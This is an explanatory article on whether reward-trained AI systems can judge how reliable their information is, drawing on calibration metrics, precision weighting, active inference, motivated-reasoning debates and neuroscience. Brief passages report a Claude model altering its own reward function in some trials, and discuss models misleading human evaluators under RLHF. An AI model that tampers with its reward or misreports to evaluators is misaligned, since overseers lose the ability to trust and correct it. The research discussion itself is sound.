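# Can systems trained for reward or engagement judge how reliable their information is?

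## What reliability, confidence, precision and reward mean

A reward-optimising system is one whose behaviour is adjusted during training to raise a numerical score. The score may come from a program that checks answers, from people who rate them, or from user activity. Most current chatbots, and many of the recommender systems that order news feeds and video queues, get some training of this kind. Some critics argue that such a system cannot judge how far to trust the information it receives, because it lacks the running estimate of each signal's precision that several theories of the brain describe. Testing that claim draws on statistics, psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, and researchers in these fields use some of the same words differently. "Precision" has two unrelated technical senses, and researchers measure "confidence" by several methods that often disagree.

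### One question, two web pages

Suppose a user asks an assistant when season 5 of the TV series *Prison Break* came out. The assistant, a language model with a search tool, retrieves two pages. The first lists April 4, 2017 as the premiere and May 30 as the finale. The second lists May 30 as the release date. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a collection of 458 search queries, as an example of misinformation. The correct date is April 4, and whoever wrote the second page probably mistook the finale for the premiere. The assistant needs four abilities to handle this question well.

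One skill is estimating a source's reliability, meaning how often, or how closely, it matches the truth. A crude method is to judge a source by its web address. A prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model to treat government sites, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets as highly credible, and blogs, forums and marketing pages as poor. This rates the type of publisher without considering the particular page's record. Noticing that two pages disagree is an even lesser skill. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for detecting contradictions between documents, treats all of them as equally trustworthy. Contradictions also often have innocent causes. Of the 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues collected, 62 involved outdated information and only 5 involved misinformation.

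The assistant also needs an estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct, which is its confidence. This can come apart from the reliability of the pages. A model may remember the date from its training data and be right to feel sure of it while both pages are worthless, or it may pick the better page and misread it. (To "feel sure" is shorthand here for assigning a high probability.)

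Stating the estimate honestly is a further step, because a model whose internal signals only narrowly favour April 4 can still give that date without a hedge. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls the match between expressed and internal uncertainty "faithful calibration" and reports that leading models largely lack it. Honesty in this sense does not guarantee accuracy, since the internal estimate can itself be wrong.

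Finally, the assistant has to act on the estimate by answering, searching again, asking the user a question or declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) presents evidence that models can use confidence signals to decide when to abstain. How much each ability matters depends on the job. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that a system that decides alone must assess its uncertainty and adjust to it, but only a system that advises a human must also report it.

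Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines metacognition, and every other faculty in its taxonomy of mental abilities, by what a system can accomplish and leaves the mechanism open. The same approach makes sense for these four abilities, because requiring a brain-like mechanism would make the critics right by definition, before anyone had looked at the evidence.

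### Where the reward comes from

Training by reward adjusts a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The reward is a number given after one or more actions. In outline, the training procedure samples some actions, compares the reward each one received with the predicted reward, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more probable. The reward received minus the predicted reward is called the reward prediction error. If an answer receives a reward of 1 when the prediction was 0.6, the error is 0.4 and similar answers become more likely.

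Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next token from the preceding ones, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It therefore produces probabilities before any training on reward, but these are probabilities of wordings, not of answers. For example, "April 4" and "4 April" are the same answer, but the probability of that answer is split between them.

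Reward training comes afterwards, and its main varieties differ in who or what supplies the score:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers usually fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model's output then serves as the reward.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests, and pays for correct ones.
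- Engagement ranking uses measured user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits. A typical recommender predicts these quantities for each candidate item, puts the items with the highest combined score at the top, and learns from what users then do. Many such systems learn by ordinary prediction, without reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but their developers still tune them to raise a measured number.

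In the *Prison Break* case, a checker with the right date on file rewards "April 4" and gives nothing for "May 30", regardless of the assistant's confidence. A human rater who doesn't know the date may go by how the answer reads. If clicks are rewarded, a click earns the same reward whether or not the date was right. In their plain form, none of these schemes scores the assistant's judgement of the two pages, so skill at judging sources can increase reward only through the answers it leads to. Developers can also reward stated probabilities directly with a proper scoring rule, under which the assistant gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

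### Calibration and discrimination

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading its token probabilities, or sampling many answers and checking how often they agree. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers all three, along with methods that group answers by meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated percentages and token probabilities do not measure the same thing.

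Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual frequency, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of its absence is the expected calibration error (ECE). Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the standard recipe. Sort the N answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap in each group between the share of right answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf), and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n in its group:

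ECE = Σ (n / N) × |acc − conf|

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its common measure, AUROC, is the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves. An equivalent calculation pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

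A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Two invented models, each with six right answers out of ten, show how far the two measures can differ.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 6 right answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | 60% | 95% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 97.4% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.386 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Its user can expect four errors but can't tell which answers they are. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is very overconfident, since the answers it rates at 95% are all wrong. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.386 if each stated value forms its own group. If all ten answers go into a single group covering 90% to 100%, the ECE drops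 to 0.374, so an ECE means little unless the grouping is also known.

Model B is easier to fix than Model A. If the pattern holds on new questions, a developer can fix Model B by relabelling 95% as 0% and 99% as 100%. Relabelling can't help Model A, because all its answers have the same number.

Real systems come close to Model A. Abbasli and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Confidence taken from the probability of the generated text had an ECE of 0.045 and an AUROC of 0.505, so it was well calibrated but had almost no ability to pick out errors. They also tried semantic entropy, which samples ten answers, clusters them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. AUROC rose slightly, to 0.542, but ECE worsened to 0.213. On another dataset, Natural Questions, switching to semantic entropy improved ECE from 0.197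 to 0.028. A calibration figure therefore applies only to a particular model, method and set of questions.

One weakness of AUROC is that it tends to rise with skill at the task, because a model that sees the difference between two options clearly has more to base its confidence on. Servajean and Servajean recommend a correction from psychology. They measure skill at the task (d′), work out how much skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings (meta-d′), and divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the model used all the available information in its confidence ratings. On three two-choice tasks, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all had ratios below 1, ranging from moderate to near-optimal.

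### Precision

Precision is the inverse of a signal's variance, so a signal that scatters less has higher precision. Precision determines how to combine signals that disagree. Machine learning also uses the word for an unrelated measure, the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged.

Take two thermometers in the same room. One reads 10 and its errors have a variance of 1. The other reads 16 with a variance of 4. Both are unbiased, so neither runs hot or cold on average, and their errors are independent. The precisions are 1/1 = 1 and 1/4 = 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is

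0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2

with a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Equal weights would give 13, with a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. That is worse than throwing the second thermometer away, which would leave a variance of 1. Weighted by precision, even the poor thermometer improves the estimate.

The same calculation can be done as an update. The first reading sets the expectation at 10. The second reading is 16, so the prediction error, the gap between expected and observed, is 6. Multiplying that error by the second reading's weight, 0.2, gives 1.2, and adding this to 10 gives 11.2 again. In brain theories, precision has this role of setting how far a surprise should move a belief. It has a similar role in active inference, a theory and design in which an agent acts both to reach preferred observations and to reduce its uncertainty. This kind of prediction error is about the state of the world,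 while a reward prediction error is about the score.

This calculation assumes that the sources are unbiased and their errors are independent. If the second thermometer had a variance of only 0.25 but always read 6 degrees too high, its precision would be 4 and its weight 0.8, making the combined estimate 4.8 degrees too high on average. Precision measures only scatter, so a source can be precise and still consistently wrong. The independence assumption fails just as easily on the web, where ten pages that copied the same mistaken date provide only as much evidence as one.

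In language-model research, Xia and colleagues treat the precision of a model's distribution of responses as a measure of its confidence. This precision describes the model's answers and need not match the precision of anything the model has read.

### Chance, ignorance and bad sources

Surveys usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, is due to chance, and more information does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, is due to ignorance, and information can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, in which case her uncertainty about whether it will rain is mostly aleatoric. Or her best estimate may be 20% with very little data behind it, in which case her uncertainty is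 mostly epistemic.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues hold that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense only within a given model of the situation, because a coin toss counts as chance only until someone measures the coin's exact motion. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the published definitions contradict one another. One of their examples amounts to a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and the learner does not know which. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as the disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many hypotheses remain.

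For a question-answering system, it may be more useful to ask what would resolve the uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separate gaps in knowledge, which call for looking something up or abstaining, from ambiguous questions, which call for a clarifying question. They distinguish both from questions with many good answers, such as "Name a desert animal." They also scored how well uncertainty estimates identify bad answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Averaged over five models, stated confidence scored 0.611 on questions with one right answer and 0.262 on questions with several.

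Reliability differs from both kinds of uncertainty. It describes how a source relates to the truth, while chance and ignorance describe how a question stands for whoever is trying to answer it. A weather service can be entirely reliable and report a 50% chance of rain. A reader can know exactly how often a gossip site is wrong, say three times in ten, and the site is still unreliable. Abbasli and colleagues list corrupted data sources among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty, which fits when the errors are random and nothing else is available to check them against. It doesn't fit the *Prison Break* pages well, because the premiere date is not a matter of chance and a broadcaster's schedule would settle it. An assistant that retrieved only the second page could have very little uncertainty of either kind and still get the date wrong.

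## The argument that reward-trained systems cannot judge reliability

Critics of reward training seldom write their argument out in steps. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge how reliable a source is, a system must encode its uncertainty, and that uncertainty must set how far new information revises its beliefs.
2. Brains do this with a mechanism distinct from the one that learns from reward.
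3. Training for reward or engagement does not produce such a mechanism.
4. Today's AI systems have no other source of it.

Therefore, today's reward-trained systems cannot judge how reliable their information is.

"Beliefs" here can simply mean the probabilities a system assigns. In the thermometer example, the weight of 0.2 on the second reading played the role that premise 1 describes.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4, as long as "mechanism" keeps the same meaning throughout. Premise 2, about brains, isn't needed for the inference, but it makes premise 3 more plausible, because if evolution needed separate machinery for precision, reward alone probably won't produce it. Premise 2 also makes it easy to misread "mechanism" as the brain's mechanism. Premise 1 requires only some way of encoding uncertainty, and a machine could have one without having the brain's.

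### Active inference in place of reward

The best-known critic of this kind is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London who developed the theory of active inference. In *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, an essay for the Montréal Review, Prakash and Friston (2026) argue that building a curious machine would mean replacing reinforcement learning with active inference. They reason that an agent chooses between possible futures by considering what its actions would lead to, and that a future can be worth choosing partly because it would resolve uncertainty. The agent can't compare futures this way without some record of its current uncertainty, so they call for "the encoding of uncertainty and confidence".

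That is a reasonable case for premise 1, at least for systems that seek information. The essay's case for premise 3 is much weaker. It reports no experiment and asserts that language models have no world model and never update. The second assertion is partly true, because a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. But its probabilities depend on the text it is given, so pasting a broadcaster's schedule into the conversation can change its answer about *Prison Break*. The essay also describes language models as merely predicting, which fits their initial training on text better than the reward training it proposes replacing.

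In an interview for VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025), Friston says that an efficient system has to quantify and store its uncertainty as part of making sense of the world. He adds that to be an agent, a language model would have to "choose who to listen to" and, strictly speaking, issue the prompts itself. This requirement concerns how a system selects sources. A system with no control over its inputs could still, in principle, be good at weighing two pages it has been given. An assistant with a search tool already meets part of Friston's condition, because it writes its own queries. Experiments would have to establish whether it chooses those queries to reduce its uncertainty.

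Prakash is chief of staff at New Sapience, where he runs institutional fundraising. The company builds products described in the essay's biographical note as "zero-hallucination systems". Friston is chief scientist at Stanhope AI. His interview appeared on the site of another company, VERSES, and in it he describes their collaboration on active inference. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, but neither piece supports it with data.

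Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, also wants AI systems to represent their uncertainty explicitly. But while Friston thinks current systems have too little agency, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would explain observations, answer questions with probabilities and learn how far to trust its own outputs.

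*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, the Predictor, in more detail. It should approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities warranted by a set of starting assumptions and a body of data. Before training, a preparation step records most text as somebody's claim. The second *Prison Break* page would enter the data as "this page stated that the release date was May 30", along with its source and date. Whether the season really came out on May 30 is a separate statement, whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. Training never uses an answer's effects on the world as a reward, so the Predictor isn't rewarded for pleasing anyone. The paper lists requirements for the preparation step but doesn't provide a working algorithm.

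Bengio and colleagues object to RLHF because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them. This worry about honesty and safety does not imply the conclusion of the numbered argument, because a system that misleads its evaluators may estimate the reliability of its information accurately and misreport the estimate.

### Reward leaking into belief

In another version of the argument, a system may encode uncertainty, but reward will distort it. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, develops this idea for human brains. If a lion mauls someone on a trip to lion country, the outcome is worse than expected, so the brain becomes less likely to plan such a trip again. Now suppose the visual cortex learned in the same way. Recognising a lion is also unpleasant, so the cortex would learn to stop recognising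 lions, and a lion would eventually kill the person. Alexander infers that reward trains the brain regions that control behaviour but mostly doesn't train the ones that form beliefs.

Alexander suspects that the separation breaks down when finding something out is itself an action. People who think they are behind on their taxes often avoid opening the program that would show whether they are. Forming political opinions involves many such actions, including choosing which sources to check and how much attention to give each. He thinks reward may also affect how much people change their beliefs when they learn an unwelcome fact. If he is right, reward interferes with the skills needed to judge reliability.

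The follow-up post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, includes a strong objection from a commenter called Fox. Fox argues that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current state of the world, so if a lion is nearby, running away beats standing still. A learner that can't observe the state directly should act on its Bayesian estimate of it, so accurate beliefs earn the most reward. In an invented example, spotting a lion and fleeing loses 10 units of reward, while missing one loses 1,000 three times in ten, or 300 on average, so the learner does better by noticing lions. Fox says people leave tax letters unopened because of a bad reward signal, since opening one hurts more than they expect to gain from it.

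Other commenters argued that the long-run harm of missing a predator outweighs the pain of seeing it. Alexander replies by imagining an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until retirement. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and until then no sale will expose a misreading. Even so, the investor doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. This suggests to Alexander that something shields perception from reward. He concedes another possibility, that reward shapes vision only in broad ways and that learning to misread arrows would ruin too much else.

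Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, describes how reward could bias beliefs without changing how they are updated. In his account, the brain learns beliefs from prediction and decisions from reward, so a person who wants a full wallet still sees that it is empty. But reward can still affect beliefs through decisions about what to read. Someone who searches for news about violent socialists and reads the top 50 stories will come to believe sincerely that socialists tend to be violent, because their beliefs update normally on a biased sample. Byrnes expects more of this in politics, where a false belief usually has no consequences for the person who holds it, than in beliefs about whether one has packed an umbrella. He guesses that any highly capable AI able to direct its own attention would have some of the same weakness, though it could learn habits that compensate.

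*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) applies the term "motivated reasoning" to language models and attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning. The paper examines the reasoning that models write out before answering. If that reasoning is slanted, the model's estimate could be distorted, or the estimate could be sound and the text could misrepresent it. Only a distorted estimate would support the leak version of the argument.

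### One score for "false" and "unwelcome"

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, blames the format of the reward. A rater may dislike an answer because it is false or because it interrupts the conversation, and RLHF typically turns both complaints into a single number. Parris writes the reward as a weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

where each f scores one aspect of the answer and each w is that aspect's weight. Suppose there are only two aspects, accuracy with a weight of 0.4 and smoothness with a weight of 0.6, and each scores 0 or 1. A smooth but false answer about *Prison Break* gets 0.6. A true answer that stops to warn the user about conflicting sources gets 0.4. Training will favour the false answer, and nothing in the two totals indicates why the true one lost.

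Combining accuracy and smoothness into one score loses less information than it might seem to. When two answers are equally smooth, the more accurate one still scores higher, so a learner can pick up the separate contribution of each quality over thousands of answers. The more serious problem in the example is that a false answer can always outscore an accurate one if it is smooth enough.

Parris proposes four separate scores, covering epistemic quality, practical usefulness, format and the disclosure of uncertainty, with special protection for the last. The idea grew partly out of audits of AI-written software, where Parris kept finding code that hid errors instead of reporting them. Parris's predictions include a lower expected calibration error and more open admissions of uncertainty, without a matching loss of helpfulness, but Parris acknowledges that none have been tested. The proposal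 also doesn't explain how to turn four scores into one change to the model without trading them off again. And it mainly addresses whether a model states its uncertainty, although a model could have a good internal estimate of how little the second page is worth and still learn not to disclose it.

### Replies from reinforcement learning

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can all arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment, which contradicts premise 3. A squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger needs perception to pick good nuts, memory to find where it stored them, and enough social skill to bluff other squirrels about the location. This reasoning extends easily to reliability. A squirrel that fell for every rival's bluff would go hungry, so reward favours learning whom to ignore. Silver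 and colleagues also point out that gathering information can take energy and time, as when an animal turns to check for a predator, and a reward-maximiser has to weigh this against the benefit.

Under the hypothesis, an ability emerges only if the environment requires it, and Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience the learning will take. They also accept clicks and thumbs-up ratings as possible rewards. An environment that rewards clicks requires skill at predicting what users will click on, but it may not require skill at judging whether a page is right. Other researchers reject the hypothesis outright. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, learning or perception. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object to the reliance on a single number, as Parris later did.

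Alignment researcher Alex Turner questions the assumption, often made by both sides, that a system trained on reward will pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), written as TurnTrout, he defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reward training need not create one. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, such as those that recognise trash, but the robot need not represent the button at all. Turner notes that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that pursue this as their goal.

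If Turner is right, a reward-trained system has no general motive to believe whatever leads to reward, and the leak version of the argument is somewhat weaker. Training could still produce bad judgement of sources, because reward strengthens whichever habits lead to it. Those habits could include comparing a page with a broadcaster's schedule or bluffing confidently.

Turner restricted his argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites a reply in which the writer gwern said that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In a later TurnTrout essay, Turner withdraws a supporting argument that assumed systems would know nothing about reward early in training, because language models have read about it before their reward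 training begins. He still defends his main thesis, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that a system can also pursue reward without tampering and that nobody has a reliable test for that.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The conclusion that reward-trained systems "cannot" judge reliability could mean that reward training can never produce a system with this ability, even in principle, or only that the rewards developers use today don't produce one. A single small artificial learner that acquired the ability from reward alone would refute the first claim but not the second, which depends on how deployed systems perform.

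Prakash and Friston come close to the strong claim. They say that AI based on language models will never do what a brain does, but that a machine built on active inference could. Parris says that the single score may be one of several causes of the trouble, which is weaker than even the weak claim. Parris does not claim that RLHF is fundamentally defective. The leak version is a matter of degree, and Byrnes expects capable systems to have some distortion but to learn to correct much of it.

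*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains an argument that helps to separate the two claims. Developers usually can't see what a system believes, so a reward based only on behaviour can't depend directly on whether the system reports its beliefs. But a football referee who is paid for every decision that an infallible video review later confirms does best by calling whatever they think most likely happened. The payment therefore gives the referee a reason to be honest, even on calls that turn out to be wrong. Random errors in the review need not remove that reason.

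The referee in this example trusts the linesmen. If the linesmen were often wrong, a referee who learned to rely on them less would earn more, so the same payment would also encourage better judgement of sources. This requires a reward that tracks the truth, such as one from a checker, rather than a click count.

### Evidence that would bear on each premise

According to premise 1, judging reliability requires encoded uncertainty. Simple rules challenge this premise because a prompt that ranks government sites above blogs often gives useful verdicts without any estimate of uncertainty. A harder test would introduce an unfamiliar source, let its record worsen, and measure whether the system reduces its reliance on the source by the right amount. Researchers could then search inside the system for a quantity that tracks the source's record, and alter that quantity to see whether reliance changes.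 A system that passed the test without containing any such quantity would be evidence against premise 1. Defenders of the premise could reply that passing the test is itself proof of encoding, but that would make the premise true by definition.

The most useful evidence for premise 2 would be brain recordings in which one signal changes with precision while reward stays constant, and another changes with reward while precision stays constant. There is already some evidence that precision and reward signals interact. Medical Xpress' *How the brain biases beliefs* (2018) describes an experiment in which people estimated their risk of an adverse event, then estimated it again after receiving new information. They revised their estimates more when the information was better than they had expected. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Biases Beliefs*, activity in a region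 associated with valuing rewards influenced another region during these revisions, and this influence predicted the size of each person's optimism bias. Separate mechanisms can still affect each other, so the result challenges the idea that the two are isolated more than it challenges premise 2. Paris School of Economics' *Motivated beliefs may root in biased reinforcement learning* (2024) raises the more radical possibility that such biases begin in reward learning.

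Testing premise 3 requires training copies of the same system under different rewards, in a setting where some sources deserve more trust than others, and then testing them on new sources. The premise covers both rewards from a correctness checker and rewards from a click counter, and the results for one could easily differ from the results for the other. A negative result might mean that the reward was wrong or that training was too short, and neither would establish the strong claim.

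Premise 4 says that nothing else supplies the missing ability. The strongest objection is that training in text prediction, which comes before any reward, might supply it. This training resembles the way beliefs form in Byrnes's account of the brain. The text includes corrections, retractions and arguments about who is lying, and predicting how those continue may require some sense of which speakers to trust. Researchers can check this by testing a model before reward training. Developers can also add an outside component, such as a program that computes semantic entropy. Whether this refutes premise 4 depends on whether the component counts as part of the system.

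## How brains weigh information by its reliability

Premise 2 claims that brains weigh information by its reliability, and that they do this with a different mechanism from the one that learns from reward. Experiments on people and animals support the first claim well. The second is harder to test because laboratory animals usually work for rewards, so a rat that is likely to be right is also likely to get its reward.

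### The gain on a prediction error

Many models of learning under uncertainty use some form of this updating rule:

new belief = old belief + gain × prediction error

gain = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance)

The prior variance is the learner's uncertainty before the signal arrives, and the signal variance is how widely the signal scatters around the truth. Suppose a learner expects a value of 10, with a prior variance of 4, and then observes 15, a prediction error of 5. If the signal variance is 1, the gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the belief moves to 14. If the signal variance is 16, the gain is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the belief moves to 11. The same rule applies to the two thermometers, with a prior variance of 1 and a signal variance of 4.

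Each update also reduces the learner's uncertainty. The new variance is (1 − gain) × prior variance, so the more reliable signal cuts it from 4 to 0.8. A second, equally reliable signal then gets a gain of 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and a third gets about 0.31. If the world never changed, a learner should give each further signal less weight.

Old evidence becomes less reliable as the true value changes. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking moving quantities, accounts for this by assuming that the true value fluctuates randomly at a known speed. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that the filter's learning rate, or gain, eventually settles at a level that depends on how fast the true value fluctuates and how noisy the observations are. In the formula, drift adds a fixed amount to the prior variance before each new signal. If the signal variance is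 6 and drift adds 1 each time, the prior variance settles at 3, because each update cuts it to 2 and drift restores it to 3. The gain is then 3/(3 + 6), or one third. If drift adds 8 instead, the prior variance settles at 12 and the gain at two thirds.

Noise therefore lowers the gain, while change raises it. A surprising observation could come from either, and a learner that mistakes one for the other will adjust its gain in the wrong direction. In an experiment, a person who learns faster when the world is changing has shown sensitivity to change, but not necessarily to an unreliable source.

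### Precision in predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory in which the brain's cortex forms a hierarchy. Each level sends predictions to the level below and receives prediction errors in return. Precision enters as a number that multiplies each error. For a single level with belief μ, an expectation m from above and a signal x from below, the belief changes at the rate

signal precision × (x − μ) − prior precision × (μ − m)

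The first term pulls the belief towards the signal and the second pulls it back towards the expectation. In the example above, m is 10, x is 15, the signal precision is 1/1 = 1 and the prior precision is 1/4 = 0.25. At μ = 14 the first term is 1 × 1 = 1 and the second is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the pulls cancel and the belief stops moving. The gain formula gave the same answer.

A network of neurons could thus arrive at the right belief through small local adjustments, without dividing one variance by another. Something would still have to set the two multipliers, and most proposals suggest that neuromodulators do this. These chemicals change neurons' gain, which is how strongly they respond to their other inputs. According to *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, the systems that release neuromodulators are well placed to change gain over wide areas because they reach much of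 the brain.

### Acetylcholine and noradrenaline

The most detailed proposal, from Yu and Dayan (2005) in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguishes expected from unexpected uncertainty. Their example is someone who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. A regular viewer knows roughly how often the forecast is wrong, so this uncertainty is expected. If the forecast suddenly becomes much less accurate, perhaps because of El Niño, the viewer faces unexpected uncertainty and may start to rely on other sources. Yu and Dayan propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline (norepinephrine) signals unexpected uncertainty.

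Their paper tests the idea by comparing a computer model with experiments that other researchers had already run. In one task, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear, and subjects respond faster when the cue is right than when it is wrong. The size of this difference shows how much they rely on the cue. Yu and Dayan assume that it is proportional to

(1 − ACh) × (1 − NE)

where ACh is the estimated chance that the cue is wrong and NE is the doubt about whether it is still the relevant cue. More acetylcholine should therefore mean less reliance on the cue. In the drug experiments they cite, nicotine, which imitates acetylcholine, reduced the difference in a dose-dependent way, and scopolamine, which blocks some of acetylcholine's effects, increased it.

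The evidence on noradrenaline comes from rats that had learned to navigate a maze by spatial cues. Without warning, the experimenters made visual cues the ones that mattered. Rats given idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline, adapted sooner than untreated rats, as did simulated rats with noradrenaline 10% above normal. Yu and Dayan point out that extra noradrenaline makes an animal readier to conclude that the rules have changed, which hinders learning when they haven't.

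The model also has a rule for when to give up on a source. The learner should conclude that the situation has changed if

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

For a cue that is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so a single miss can cast doubt on it. For a cue that is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, and the learner should attribute an occasional miss to chance. This is close to what premise 1 requires, because the learner estimates how often a source fails and uses that estimate to interpret each new failure.

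The model matches the data only qualitatively, and drugs such as nicotine have many effects besides the one in the model. Later evidence is encouraging but limited. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, a review, describes one study that manipulated acetylcholine, noradrenaline and dopamine with drugs. The study broadly confirmed the roles proposed for the first two and linked dopamine to the selection of actions. The review calls such joint studies rare and adds that brains might also convey precision by synchronising the rhythms of different cortical areas. *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine* points out that the earlier theory covered how to draw conclusions from a signal of given quality but left out the possibility that paying attention is itself an action. If it is, an animal has to decide when attention is worth paying, so the theory has to include costs and rewards again.

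### Learning rates that follow change

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) gives direct evidence that people adjust their gain. In the experiment, 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants had the changeable phase first.

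The design separates information from reward unusually well. Each colour had a randomly varying points value, shown in advance, so participants often bet on the less likely colour because it was worth more points. They found out which colour was correct whatever they bet, and this was the only thing worth learning because the points had no pattern.

Participants gave more weight to each new outcome in the changeable phase than in the stable one. Their average learning rates were within one standard error of those of a Bayesian learner, a program that estimates how quickly the odds are changing and adjusts its learning rate to match. The Bayesian learner also predicted individual choices slightly better than ordinary reward-learning models did, even though it had fewer adjustable numbers and its learning rate was never fitted to anyone's behaviour. In the supplement, Behrens and colleagues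 report that it predicted 87% of choices, against 85% for a model with one fitted learning rate per person and 86% for a model with a separate rate for each phase.

In a second experiment, another 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner. While they watched the outcome, and only then, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility, meaning how changeable the odds were. No other region passed the statistical threshold. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the reward received, the prediction error and eight other variables. People with a stronger effect also had higher learning rates on average. However, the behavioural difference between the stable and changeable phases was only a trend in the scanner, though it had been clear in the first experiment.

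That is nearly the evidence premise 2 needs, a brain signal that tracks how much to learn, separately from reward. The signal's location is less certain than its existence. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* cites later work suggesting that the anterior cingulate responds to prediction errors and not specifically to volatility. The better candidate may be the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that produces noradrenaline. *The influence of the noradrenergic system on optimal control of neural plasticity* reports that pupil size, an indirect measure of locus coeruleus activity, tracked volatility while people were choosing. The paper suggests that the locus coeruleus computes volatility from prediction errors it receives from the cingulate. If so, the volatility signal is distinct from the prediction errors but depends on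 them.

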